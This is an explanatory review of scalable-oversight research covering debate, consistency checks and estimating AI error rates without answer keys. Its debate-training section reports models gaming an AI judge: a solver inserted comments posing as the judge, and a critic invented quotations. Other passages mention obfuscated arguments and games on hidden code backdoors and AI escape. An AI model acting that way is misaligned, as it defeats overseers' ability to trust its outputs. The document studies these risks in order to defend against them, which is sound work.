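*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested AI-written sub-questions on 106 freelancers. Each answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, they made a first guess, read GPT-4's answer, knowing that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received sub-questions from GPT-4 suggesting what to look up. For example, when they had to choose the better Lojban translation of a sentence about crying at a funeral, GPT-4 suggested looking up the two verbs that differed.

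| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 75% |
| People with GPT-4's answer | 74% |
| People with GPT-4's answer and sub-questions | 73% |
| Ten people with no AI help | 73% |

So the freelancers would have done about as well by accepting every answer without research. The questions weren't impossible to research, since two of the ten people without AI help scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 freelancers. (Two others in that group scored only 50% and 58%.)

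People in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains some true statements, and people may have become more confident in the conclusion each time they confirmed one. The last 39 participants, who were offered a $15 bonus for each correct answer, also became more confident in wrong answers.

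Poor sub-questions probably contributed, because specialists thought only about 40% were likely to help. A 2023 model wrote them, and a current model would probably write better ones. Recchia and colleagues also tried an automated version that split each answer into single facts, searched the web for each and combined the results. This version was no more accurate than asking a model directly.

The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) similarly concludes that supervising a model's work step by step has done well in mathematics, where individual steps can be verified, but that open-ended work often has no steps a supervisor can verify.

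### Splitting up what the user wants

Decomposition may be more useful before the work starts. Someone who asks an AI system to build a website often can't list everything it should do, but can choose between options. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, built a system that divides a request such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform" into a tree of topics. For each topic, it asks the user to select or rank a few options, or answer "don't care" or "don't know". It uses the answers to revise the remaining topics, then writes a detailed requirements document.

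To test it, Zhou and colleagues wrote requirements for 37 cases based on real websites and treated these as what the user wanted. An AI model played a non-expert user who knew the requirements but started with only a short request. The score was the share of requirements the final document met.

| Model writing the document | No conversation | Ordinary conversation | Small choices |
|---|---|---|---|
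| GPT-5 | 48% | 50% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 57% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46% | 36% | 55% |

The paper's headline improvement of 54% compares the last two figures for Gemini. The improvement over no conversation is smaller, at 19%, because ordinary conversation made Gemini's document worse than no conversation did. Zhou and colleagues also tried the system with one real non-expert on ten cases, and the scores rose as that person answered more questions.

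These scores measure whether the document matches what the user wants, which the user knows, but not whether the finished software works correctly. The charity manager could use such a system to say which test matters or whether to include pupils who joined late, but would have to choose "don't know" if asked whether the analysis should allow for pupils being grouped in schools. Zhou and colleagues also warn that the system may build on an early misunderstanding, and they don't intend it for safety-critical work.

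### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than either decides who wins. The method assumes that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one, so that the honest side wins if both argue as well as they can.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) explains that part of the case for debate comes from the theory of computation. A judge who can solve only the problems in P can also check answers to problems in NP, because an adviser can hand over a solution, such as a finished Sudoku. Debate is meant to extend this to PSPACE, a class that most computer scientists believe is much larger. PSPACE includes questions about certain games, such as whether White has a move that wins however Black replies. An adviser can't hand over a short solution because there are too many possible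 replies. In a debate, one side names a move for White, the other names the reply it considers strongest, and they continue until the judge only has to look at one final position. If White can win, the side arguing for Black has no reply that prevents it.

This result assumes debaters who play perfectly and a judge who reads the final position correctly. In the tutoring example, one model criticizes the report for ignoring the schools. The other replies that pupils in the same school are barely alike, with a *ρ* of 0.02, so the correction is small. The first insists that *ρ* is 0.15. The debate now depends on this one number, because the report's finding stays statistically significant at 0.02 but not at 0.15. Anyone with the spreadsheet and a statistics program can calculate *ρ*, but a manager who has only the two arguments may believe the more confident model.

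A dishonest debater might also make an argument so complicated that the opponent can't show the judge which step is wrong. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and some newer theoretical versions of debate are designed to prevent it.

### Less information or less skill

Debate experiments need a judge weaker than the debaters, and many early experiments created this gap by hiding information from the judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues used reading questions with two possible answers. Each debater could read the passage and argued for one answer over several rounds, while the judge saw only the debate. They swapped the order of the answers to cancel out any preference for the first one.

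Khan and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong. Judges did better with debate. They became more accurate when the debaters were made more persuasive, but less accurate when the consultant was.

When a debater quotes a passage hidden from the judge, the judge gets evidence they could have understood without help. The charity manager already has the whole report and the spreadsheet, and lacks only the skill to interpret them.

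Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested both situations in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), with weaker AI models as judges. On mathematics, programming and logic questions that the judges could see in full, they did not consistently do better with debate than by answering the questions themselves. When the stronger model chose which answer to defend, adding an opponent helped the judge if that answer was wrong, but tended to hurt if it was right.

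*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests judges that lack only skill. A strong model answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defended its answer. A critic said whether it agreed, and a weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. Compared with having no critic, debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models tested and made no measurable difference in the other two. In those three pairs, the rate at which the judge missed errors fell by 7 to 10 points.

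In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the others, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critic. Without a critic, one of these judges worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts, but with a critic it did so in only 16% to 31%. Later rounds of argument changed very few verdicts, so a single critique was almost as good as a full debate in this experiment. These conditions are a plausible explanation, but with only five pairs, it could be wrong.

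### Human judges in debates

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested non-experts without hiding any information from them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about ten little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants chose between two statements, read a short debate about them and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among participants who instead questioned a single model arguing for an assigned answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

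This is some of the best evidence that debate can help people who lack knowledge of a subject, but the effect is modest. The percentages imply that 92 people judged the debates, so 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten points and may be no better than guessing. The debate group also started with more wrong answers, so it had more to correct.

The results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma 3 4B, the smallest judge tested, fell from 72% to 48%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found AI judges more useful. On claims about COVID-19, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for people.

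In a less demanding version of debate, the overseer reads a model's arguments for both answers. Recchia and colleagues tried this in another experiment, with 192 people who each discussed four two-choice questions with an older OpenAI model. The model's initial answers were right for three of the four. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers.

Participants were right 71% of the time, so they too would have done better by accepting every initial answer. Those who read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. The arguments seemed to help when the model's initial answer was wrong, but Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison.

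Participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's initial answer was wrong. In 40 of those 72, they caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. In another 20, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. Neither route would help much with a model that is consistently wrong.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the exam questions from Bowman and colleagues' experiment. People who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to answer correctly. This suggests that some of the benefit came from people simply answering when they knew the answer and accepting the model's answer when they didn't. That strategy becomes less useful as models learn what only people used to know.

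### Training models to debate

Wen and colleagues found that training can teach a model to exploit its judges' mistakes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic prevents this. RLAIF is a version of RLHF in which an AI model replaces the human judges. The researchers trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge, and used the correct answers only to measure the results.

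The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution. The solver's reward was *r*, the share of verdicts in its favour. In the debate version, a critic argued that the solution was wrong and received 1 − *r*. One model learned both the solver and critic roles.

Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver learned tricks such as inserting comments written as if by the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost all of its solutions contained these comments. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held up. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. The steadier accuracy matters more than the slightly higher peak, because someone without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

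But the critic learned tricks too. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also left less room to explain subtle errors. When the judge was deliberately weakened, the critic often invented quotations from the solution.

Another test by Kenton and colleagues bears directly on the assumption that the truth is easier to defend. They used the true answers to train a critic to recognise wrong solutions, and it learned to do so accurately. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the true verdict, it improved only slowly. So a critic that can tell correct solutions from wrong ones may still have trouble persuading a weak judge.

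### How success falls as the capability gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how an overseer's chance of success depends on the difference in ability. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer's rating is *G* and the opponent's is *H*, then

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time. Engels and colleagues gave each model separate ratings for overseeing and for evading oversight in four games, then compared these with its general rating on Chatbot Arena. Separate ratings are useful because a 400-point gap in general ability can be a larger or smaller gap in a particular game.

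They also studied chains of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. Shorter steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. If each of three steps has an 80% chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is only 51% (0.8³). The table shows their estimates for a general gap of 400 points, using the best number of steps for each game.

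| Game | Overseer's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the correct side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Spot malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system escaping, in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better than the rest largely because a judge could be right 50% of the time by tossing a coin. At this gap, the debate gave the judge almost no help.

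Encouragingly, Engels and colleagues found that more capable judges chose the correct side more often, and that more capable debaters did not make judges less accurate. Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions stayed equally hard throughout, so the better judges may simply have known more of the answers. On reading questions, the judge also could not see the article, so part of the difficulty was missing information.

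In the code game, more capable models won more often because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those of weaker models. All these figures come from models that researchers had told to play a role, and a model that was really trying to evade oversight might behave differently.

### Who checks the helper?

One objection to all these methods is that the helper is also an AI system, whose work the overseer may be unable to judge. Saunders and colleagues reply that developers can start with simpler tasks, where people are able to evaluate the help, train a model on them, and then use it to help people evaluate harder tasks. This works only as long as judging the help remains easier than judging the original work. The help is easier to judge in the school averages example, but not when two critics disagree about a logarithmic scale.

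Supporters of debate reply that the judge doesn't have to trust either model, because each gains by exposing the other's errors. Kenton and colleagues tested a mild version of this by instructing the solver to give wrong answers. During training, the solver learned to ignore the instruction, and its accuracy recovered to about the usual peak. When they also told the critic to mislead the weakened judge, the solver still recovered, but the critic kept inventing errors and the judge kept believing them.

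Elasky and colleagues propose that overseers test a critic before relying on it, using tasks with known answers to measure whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. This could keep overseers from using a critic that adds nothing. So far they have tried the test only on code and logic puzzles, and they leave open whether the same conditions would predict success on a research plan or an experimental design.

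## Estimating errors without an answer key

An overseer who can't tell whether a particular answer is right may still be able to estimate how many are wrong. The flagged-share formula gives this estimate if the overseer knows how often the reviewer misses errors and raises false alarms. Without an answer key to measure those rates, the overseer can still use logic alone to find a minimum number of errors. Specialists who know part of the answer, or several judges whose mistakes are unrelated, can provide an estimate of the total, but it can be badly wrong if its assumptions are false.

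### Counting contradictions

Suppose a layperson asks a chatbot whether it is safe to add ibuprofen to warfarin, and later asks whether it is safe to add warfarin to ibuprofen. Whether the two drugs interact doesn't depend on the order, so if the chatbot says no the first time and yes the second, one of the answers is wrong. The layperson can know this without any pharmacology.

Contradictions between a model's answers give a minimum error count. Suppose an overseer asks a model 100 yes-or-no questions and, separately, the opposite of each one. In 12 of the 100 pairs, the model says yes to both or no to both, so at least 12 of its 200 answers are wrong. The answers in each of the other 88 pairs are consistent but could both be wrong, so the total number of errors could be as low as 12 or as high as 188.

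Several contradictions can involve the same answer, so the overseer can't always count each one as a separate error. If one answer contradicts ten others, a single mistake might explain all ten contradictions. The number of errors is at least the smallest number of answers that the overseer would have to remove to leave no contradictions.

The same logic applies to two judges. If they review the same 100 answers and disagree about 30 of them, they made at least 30 mistakes between them, so one of them made at least 15. An overseer who needs both judges to be 90% accurate then knows that at least one isn't. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, calls such tests "no-knowledge alarms" and builds them from each judge's totals alone. In one example, human graders and GPT-4 compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers. The humans preferred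 the second answer 10 times and GPT-4 preferred it 18 times, so an overseer can tell that they disagreed on at least 8 pairs without seeing the individual verdicts.

*A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (2024) compares its alarm to a smoke detector, which can warn of a problem without identifying the cause. But judges who behave alike never set off the alarm, whether they are right or wrong, so complete agreement does not rule out error.

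### Testing programs whose answers nobody knows

Software testers faced this problem long before language models. They normally compare a program's output with the right output, and call whatever supplies the right output a test oracle. In 1982, the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker pointed out in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* that many programs don't have one. Someone may have written the program to find an answer they didn't know, or it may produce more output than anyone can check. She suggested, among other things, writing a second program separately and comparing the two programs' outputs, and testing the program on simple cases with known answers.

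Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed another approach, metamorphic testing, in 1998. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output. For example, someone who doesn't know the shortest route between two towns can add a road to the map and run the program again. Adding a road can't make the shortest route longer, so if the program returns a longer distance, it has a bug. A program that always answers "0 km" would pass this test, though, so testers need several kinds of test to catch different bugs.

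### Chess positions, forecasts and bail decisions

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) applied metamorphic testing to AI systems whose answers people can't judge. They looked for questions whose right answers must be related in a way that a person can verify, then checked whether the system's answers were related in that way.

Their clearest case is chess. Leela Chess Zero gives each position a score from −1 (the player to move will lose) to 1 (they will win). It plays far better than any human, so people can't say exactly what score a position should get. But even a beginner can see that turning the board around doesn't change who is winning when there are no pawns and nobody can castle. The table shows how often Leela's score changed when it should have stayed almost the same.

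| Change to the position | Positions tested | Score changed by more than 0.05 | Score changed by more than 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board with no pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% |
| Play the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% |
| Swap the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but some were serious. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After Black played the move Leela recommended, the estimate fell to 0%, because the move was a blunder. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A program that deliberately looked for failures found up to nine times as many large ones as random testing did, so random tests may find few failures only because they are not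 thorough enough.

Fluri and colleagues tested forecasts by GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, both now old models, for consistency. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, but GPT-4's total was off by more than 20 percentage points for 10.9% of questions, and GPT-3.5-turbo's for 52.6%. The models also sometimes predicted a slower 100 metres world record for a later year, which is impossible because a record only changes when someone beats it.

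The researchers then told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together. Its rate of large errors on opposite questions fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its rate of large differences between answers to reworded versions of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. So improving a model's results on one consistency test doesn't necessarily make it more consistent in general.

In one of the legal tests, Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo details of 1,560 real suspects, along with ten altered versions of each suspect's criminal record. For 78 suspects, or 5%, the model refused bail on the original record but granted it after the researchers had made the record worse. At least one decision in each pair must be wrong, even if nobody can say which suspects should get bail. Another model predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. When the researchers reworded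 the fact this model weighted most heavily, without changing its meaning, half of its "no violation" predictions flipped.

These tests produce few false alarms because the rules hold whatever the right answers are. The main exception is a badly written test, such as a rewording that slightly changes the question. But the tests can miss almost any number of errors, and Fluri and colleagues warn that finding no contradictions doesn't mean there are no bugs.

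### Whether consistent models are more accurate

A forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance is perfectly consistent about opposites and rewordings, but useless. Consistency could still be a helpful sign if, in practice, models that contradict themselves less also tend to be right more often. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested this with ten kinds of consistency check and two sets of questions with known outcomes, one from forecasting websites and the other from news articles.

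One way to measure a forecaster's inconsistency is by how much money someone could be sure of making from it. Suppose a forecaster gives both the Republicans and the Democrats a 60% chance of winning an election. Someone could sell the forecaster a bet on each party for 60 cents, with each bet paying $1 if that party wins. The seller would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1.

The most useful check concerned conditional probabilities. If a team has a 50% chance of reaching the final, and a 40% chance of winning if it gets there, its chance of winning the tournament must be 20%. Models that failed this check more badly also tended to make less accurate forecasts. The correlation (1 would be perfect) was 0.92 on the website questions and 0.71 on the news questions. The check on opposites was much less reliable. Its correlation was 0.60 on the website questions and −0.36 on the news questions,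 which means that models that contradicted themselves more about opposites tended to forecast slightly better on the news questions.

These results come from a small group of models, and better models are often both more consistent and more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but accuracy and consistency on other checks didn't reliably improve. An overseer might use the conditional check to choose between forecasters, but the check would probably become less informative if developers trained models to pass it.

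Asking a model the same question repeatedly is the simplest consistency check and one of the weakest. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, collected 265,000 answers to difficult mathematics and science questions, sampling 50 at a time. In one group of results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, about 80% or more of the samples agreed in 77% of cases, and 48% of those highly consistent answers were wrong.

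### Experts who can only rule out an answer

To get an estimate instead of a minimum, the overseer needs some information about the right answers. A cardiologist may not know what disease a patient has but may be sure that it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from judgements like this.

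Suppose the system answers multiple-choice questions with *K* options, and its accuracy is *A*. For each question, a specialist rules out one wrong option, and every wrong option is equally likely to be the one excluded. When the system is right, its answer never matches the excluded option. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of the *K* − 1 wrong options, so its answer matches the excluded one with probability 1/(*K* − 1). If *r* is the share of all questions on which the system chose the excluded option, then

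*r* = (1 − *A*) / (*K* − 1), so *A* = 1 − (*K* − 1)*r*.

With four options and *r* = 5%, the accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.05 = 85%. Specialists catch about one in three of the system's errors, so the system makes about three times as many errors as they catch.

An overseer can get a randomly chosen wrong option without already knowing the right one. Yin and colleagues pick any of the *K* options at random and ask the specialist responsible for it whether it is correct. If the specialist says no, the overseer has a wrong option. If the specialist says yes, the overseer has the right answer and can use it as part of an ordinary answer key. Both kinds of question can then be combined into one estimate, with more weight on whichever kind gives the more precise estimate.

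The choice must be random because an expert asked simply to "rule something out" would probably choose whatever is easiest to rule out. The table shows how this could affect the estimate for a system whose true accuracy is 85% on four-option questions.

| What the specialists do | *r* | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude a random wrong option | 5% | 85% |
| Exclude an absurd option that the system never chooses | 0% | 100% |
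| Exclude the most tempting wrong option, which the system chooses whenever it is wrong | 15% | 55% |
| Choose at random, but exclude the right answer by mistake on 5% of questions | 9% | 73% |

In the last row, when the specialist excluded the right answer, the system had usually chosen it, so the specialist's mistakes look like the system's. The formula then multiplies them by three.

An excluded option also carries less information than a right answer. To match the precision of *n* right answers, the overseer needs about *n* × (1 + (*K* − 2)/*A*) exclusions, where *K* is the number of options and *A* is the accuracy. That is 3.4 times as many with four options and 85% accuracy, and 71 times as many with 16 options and 20% accuracy.

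Yin and colleagues tested the method on questions with known answers, using 300 exclusions per run, or 120 for GPQA. The estimates in the table are averages over three runs.

| Questions | Accuracy from the full answer key | Estimate from exclusions alone | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exams (MedQA) | 92.7% | 92.7% | 1.5 points |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 59.5% | 59.2% | 3.8 points |
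| Many subjects, with up to ten options (MMLU-Pro) | 78.0% | 77.0% | 12.5 points |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 44.2% | 48.4% | 10.8 points |

The average estimates were close to the true figures, but a single run could be far off, especially when there were many options or the model was often wrong. When the researchers combined exclusions with some right answers, the average estimates came within a point of the figure from the full answer key on every row except GPQA, where they were almost six points too high. The method did worse on the task of sorting Japanese companies' financial reports into 16 industries. On a small set of reports, exclusions alone gave an estimated accuracy of 11%, compared with 19% from a sample of right answers.

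No specialists took part in these tests. Yin and colleagues generated the exclusions from the answer keys, so their results support the mathematics but don't show how often a real cardiologist would wrongly rule out heart disease. The specialists' fields might also overlap or leave gaps.

The method also needs a fixed list of possible answers. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended problems can be given such a list. For example, when a large computer system fails, engineers may be able to rule out their own components even if none of them knows where the fault is. It's harder to see how this would work for a research plan or the tutoring charity's statistical report.

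### Working out accuracy from agreement

Sometimes nobody can rule anything out, but several judges are willing to give an opinion. Suppose three judges, who could be people or AI models, each decide whether the same 1,000 claims are true. The overseer doesn't know the right answers but can count how often each pair of judges agrees. Those three numbers are enough to work out each judge's accuracy, provided that:

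- the judges' errors are independent, so that one judge's mistake on a claim doesn't make another's more likely;
- each judge is equally accurate on true claims and false claims;
- each judge does better than chance.

Two judges agree when they are both right or both wrong. If their accuracies are *a*₁ and *a*₂, then

agreement = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂).

Now let *m*₁₂ = 2 × agreement − 1. Multiplying out the brackets shows that

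*m*₁₂ = (2*a*₁ − 1)(2*a*₂ − 1).

The quantity 2*a* − 1 is 0 for a judge who guesses and 1 for a perfect judge. The other two pairs give similar equations for *m*₁₃ and *m*₂₃. Multiplying *m*₁₂ by *m*₁₃ and dividing by *m*₂₃ cancels everything about the second and third judges, which leaves

2*a*₁ − 1 = √(*m*₁₂*m*₁₃ / *m*₂₃).

Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the claims, judges 1 and 3 on 70%, and judges 2 and 3 on 65%. Then *m*₁₂ = 0.48, *m*₁₃ = 0.40 and *m*₂₃ = 0.30. The formula gives √(0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30) = 0.8 for judge 1, which means 90% accuracy. The same calculation gives 80% for judge 2 and 75% for judge 3. Researchers who build training data from unreliable sources also use this calculation, which *Fast and Three-rious* (2020) calls the "triplet method".

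The condition about chance matters because you can't tell from agreement alone whether a group is usually right or usually wrong. Three judges with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 25% would agree exactly as often as these three do.

The calculation also needs many items when some of the judges are weak. With only 200 claims, an agreement rate of 65% has a margin of error of almost seven points. If judges 2 and 3 happened to agree on 60% of the claims instead of 65%, the formula would give judge 1 an accuracy of 99% instead of 90%.

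### Medical tests without a gold standard

Medical researchers need calculations like this when they evaluate a new diagnostic test and the existing test is also imperfect. If they treated the existing test as correct, they would count the new test as wrong whenever it was right and the existing test was wrong.

In *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (1980), Hui and Walter showed how researchers can estimate the error rates of two imperfect tests without knowing who has the disease, by giving both tests to two groups with different disease rates. In one group, the results fall into four categories (both positive, both negative, only the first positive, or only the second positive), which give three independent numbers. But there are five unknowns, which are each test's detection rate and false alarm rate and the group's disease rate. A second group adds three more numbers and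 only one more unknown, its own disease rate. With six numbers and six unknowns, researchers can usually solve for everything. They have to assume that each test is equally accurate in both groups and that the tests' errors are independent among people who have the disease and among people who don't.

Adding a third test has a similar effect. Three tests produce eight possible combinations of results, so one group gives seven independent numbers for seven unknowns. An overseer with three judges and enough claims can therefore use all eight combinations of verdicts, instead of just the three agreement rates, and no longer has to assume that each judge is equally accurate on true and false claims.

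Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate errors for any number of observers and categories, using doctors' assessments of patients as their example. In one version, the calculation first treats the majority opinion on each patient as correct and estimates each doctor's errors from that. It then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to the more reliable doctors, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. The basic version assumes that the doctors' errors are independent.

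The assumption that tests err independently often fails in medicine. Two blood tests that look for the same antibody will both miss a newly infected patient who hasn't produced it yet. If researchers treat the tests as independent, they take this shared mistake as evidence that both tests are accurate.

### What shared errors do to the estimate

In the example with three judges, judge 1 is wrong on 10% of the claims and judge 2 on 20%. If their errors are independent, they are both wrong on 2% and agree on 74%. If they instead learned from the same sources, so that they are both wrong on 8%, they agree on 86%, even though their individual accuracies haven't changed.

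| | True accuracy | Estimate if errors are independent | Estimate if judges 1 and 2 share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 90% | 90% | 99% |
| Judge 2 | 80% | 80% | 87% |
| Judge 3 | 75% | 75% | 70% |

The formula counts the extra agreement as extra accuracy. It also scores judge 3 too low, because judge 3 doesn't share the others' mistakes. An overseer who used these estimates to decide which judge to drop would drop the only independent one.

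With three judges, the agreement rates can't be used to detect this problem, because the formula uses all three rates. A fourth judge makes a check possible. If all errors are independent, the products *m*₁₂*m*₃₄, *m*₁₃*m*₂₄ and *m*₁₄*m*₂₃ should be equal, apart from chance variation. If judges 1 and 2 share errors, the first product will be larger than the other two.

But this check cannot detect misconceptions that all the judges share. Suppose popular belief is right on 80% of the claims. If each judge follows popular belief except for occasional independent slips, the agreement rates will pass the check, but the formula will measure how often each judge matches popular belief. A judge who matches it 90% of the time will appear to be 90% accurate but will really be only 74% accurate (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2).

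### Programs that failed together

Engineers had hoped to make software safer by having separate teams write the same program and taking a vote among the versions' outputs. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson tested whether the versions would fail independently. Students at two universities worked from the same specification to write 27 versions of a program for deciding whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million test cases.

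Most versions of the program failed rarely and some never failed, but two or more failed on the same case 1,255 times, far more than if their failures had been independent. The students had written the programs separately and hadn't copied from one another, so the shared failures apparently arose because some parts of the problem were hard for many people.

### Shared errors among language models

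Language models have more in common than those students did, because developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of questions with four options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, where most questions had ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

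Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This could become a bigger problem as models improve, because although they will make fewer errors, another good model may be less likely to spot those that remain.

Kim and colleagues also used models to grade other models. If a grader makes the same mistake as the model it grades, it marks the wrong answer as correct. Graders therefore overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. They underestimated the accuracy of stronger models, because they marked correct answers as wrong when they couldn't produce those answers themselves.

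Later measurements have given similar results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), researchers gave three language models 84 items that a different kind of grading model had judged wrongly with high confidence. The language models repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected.

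### Nine judges and about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) worked out how much independent information a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven companies read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference standard was the majority view of 100 people.

Kohli measured the correlation between the errors of each pair of models. A correlation of 0 means that their errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they make exactly the same errors. If the average correlation is *c*, then *k* judges are worth about

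*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*c*)

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent judges. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as its best member's 71.8%. Kohli calculated that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. The models were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02%.

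Part of the problem could be that many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so some shared "errors" may have been reasonable readings. But even on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only about 2.7 independent judges. On a different task, choosing the better of two chatbot answers, they were equivalent to 2.0. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation between them from 0.39 to 0.46. Choosing models from different companies made little difference, with an average correlation of 0.39 compared with 0.44 for models from the same company.

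These correlations are large enough to distort the agreement formula's estimates. If each pair of judges in the earlier example had a correlation of 0.39, the formula would estimate their accuracies at about 92%, 90% and 86%, when the true figures are 90%, 80% and 75%. This time the formula overestimates all three judges, and it overestimates the weakest the most.

More elaborate calculations don't solve the problem. Dawid and Skene's method got 70.7% of Kohli's main set of items right, slightly fewer than a simple majority vote did. Even when Kohli used the right answers to give better judges more weight, the improvement was small. Groups of people seemed to be about twice as independent as the models. This suggests that replacing some of the models with people could help, though Kohli didn't test a mixed panel.

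### Using contradictions to find shared errors

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the two reasons why a pair of models might accept the same false claim. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and *c* is the correlation between their errors, then

share of false claims that both accept = *p*₁*p*₂ + *c* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

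The rate at which two models make the same error is the rate that independent errors would produce, plus an extra amount from shared errors. Reducing the correlation shrinks only the extra amount. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on five sets of claims, using simple classifiers called probes to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe the share rose slightly. A more accurate second model may therefore be more useful than one from a different company.

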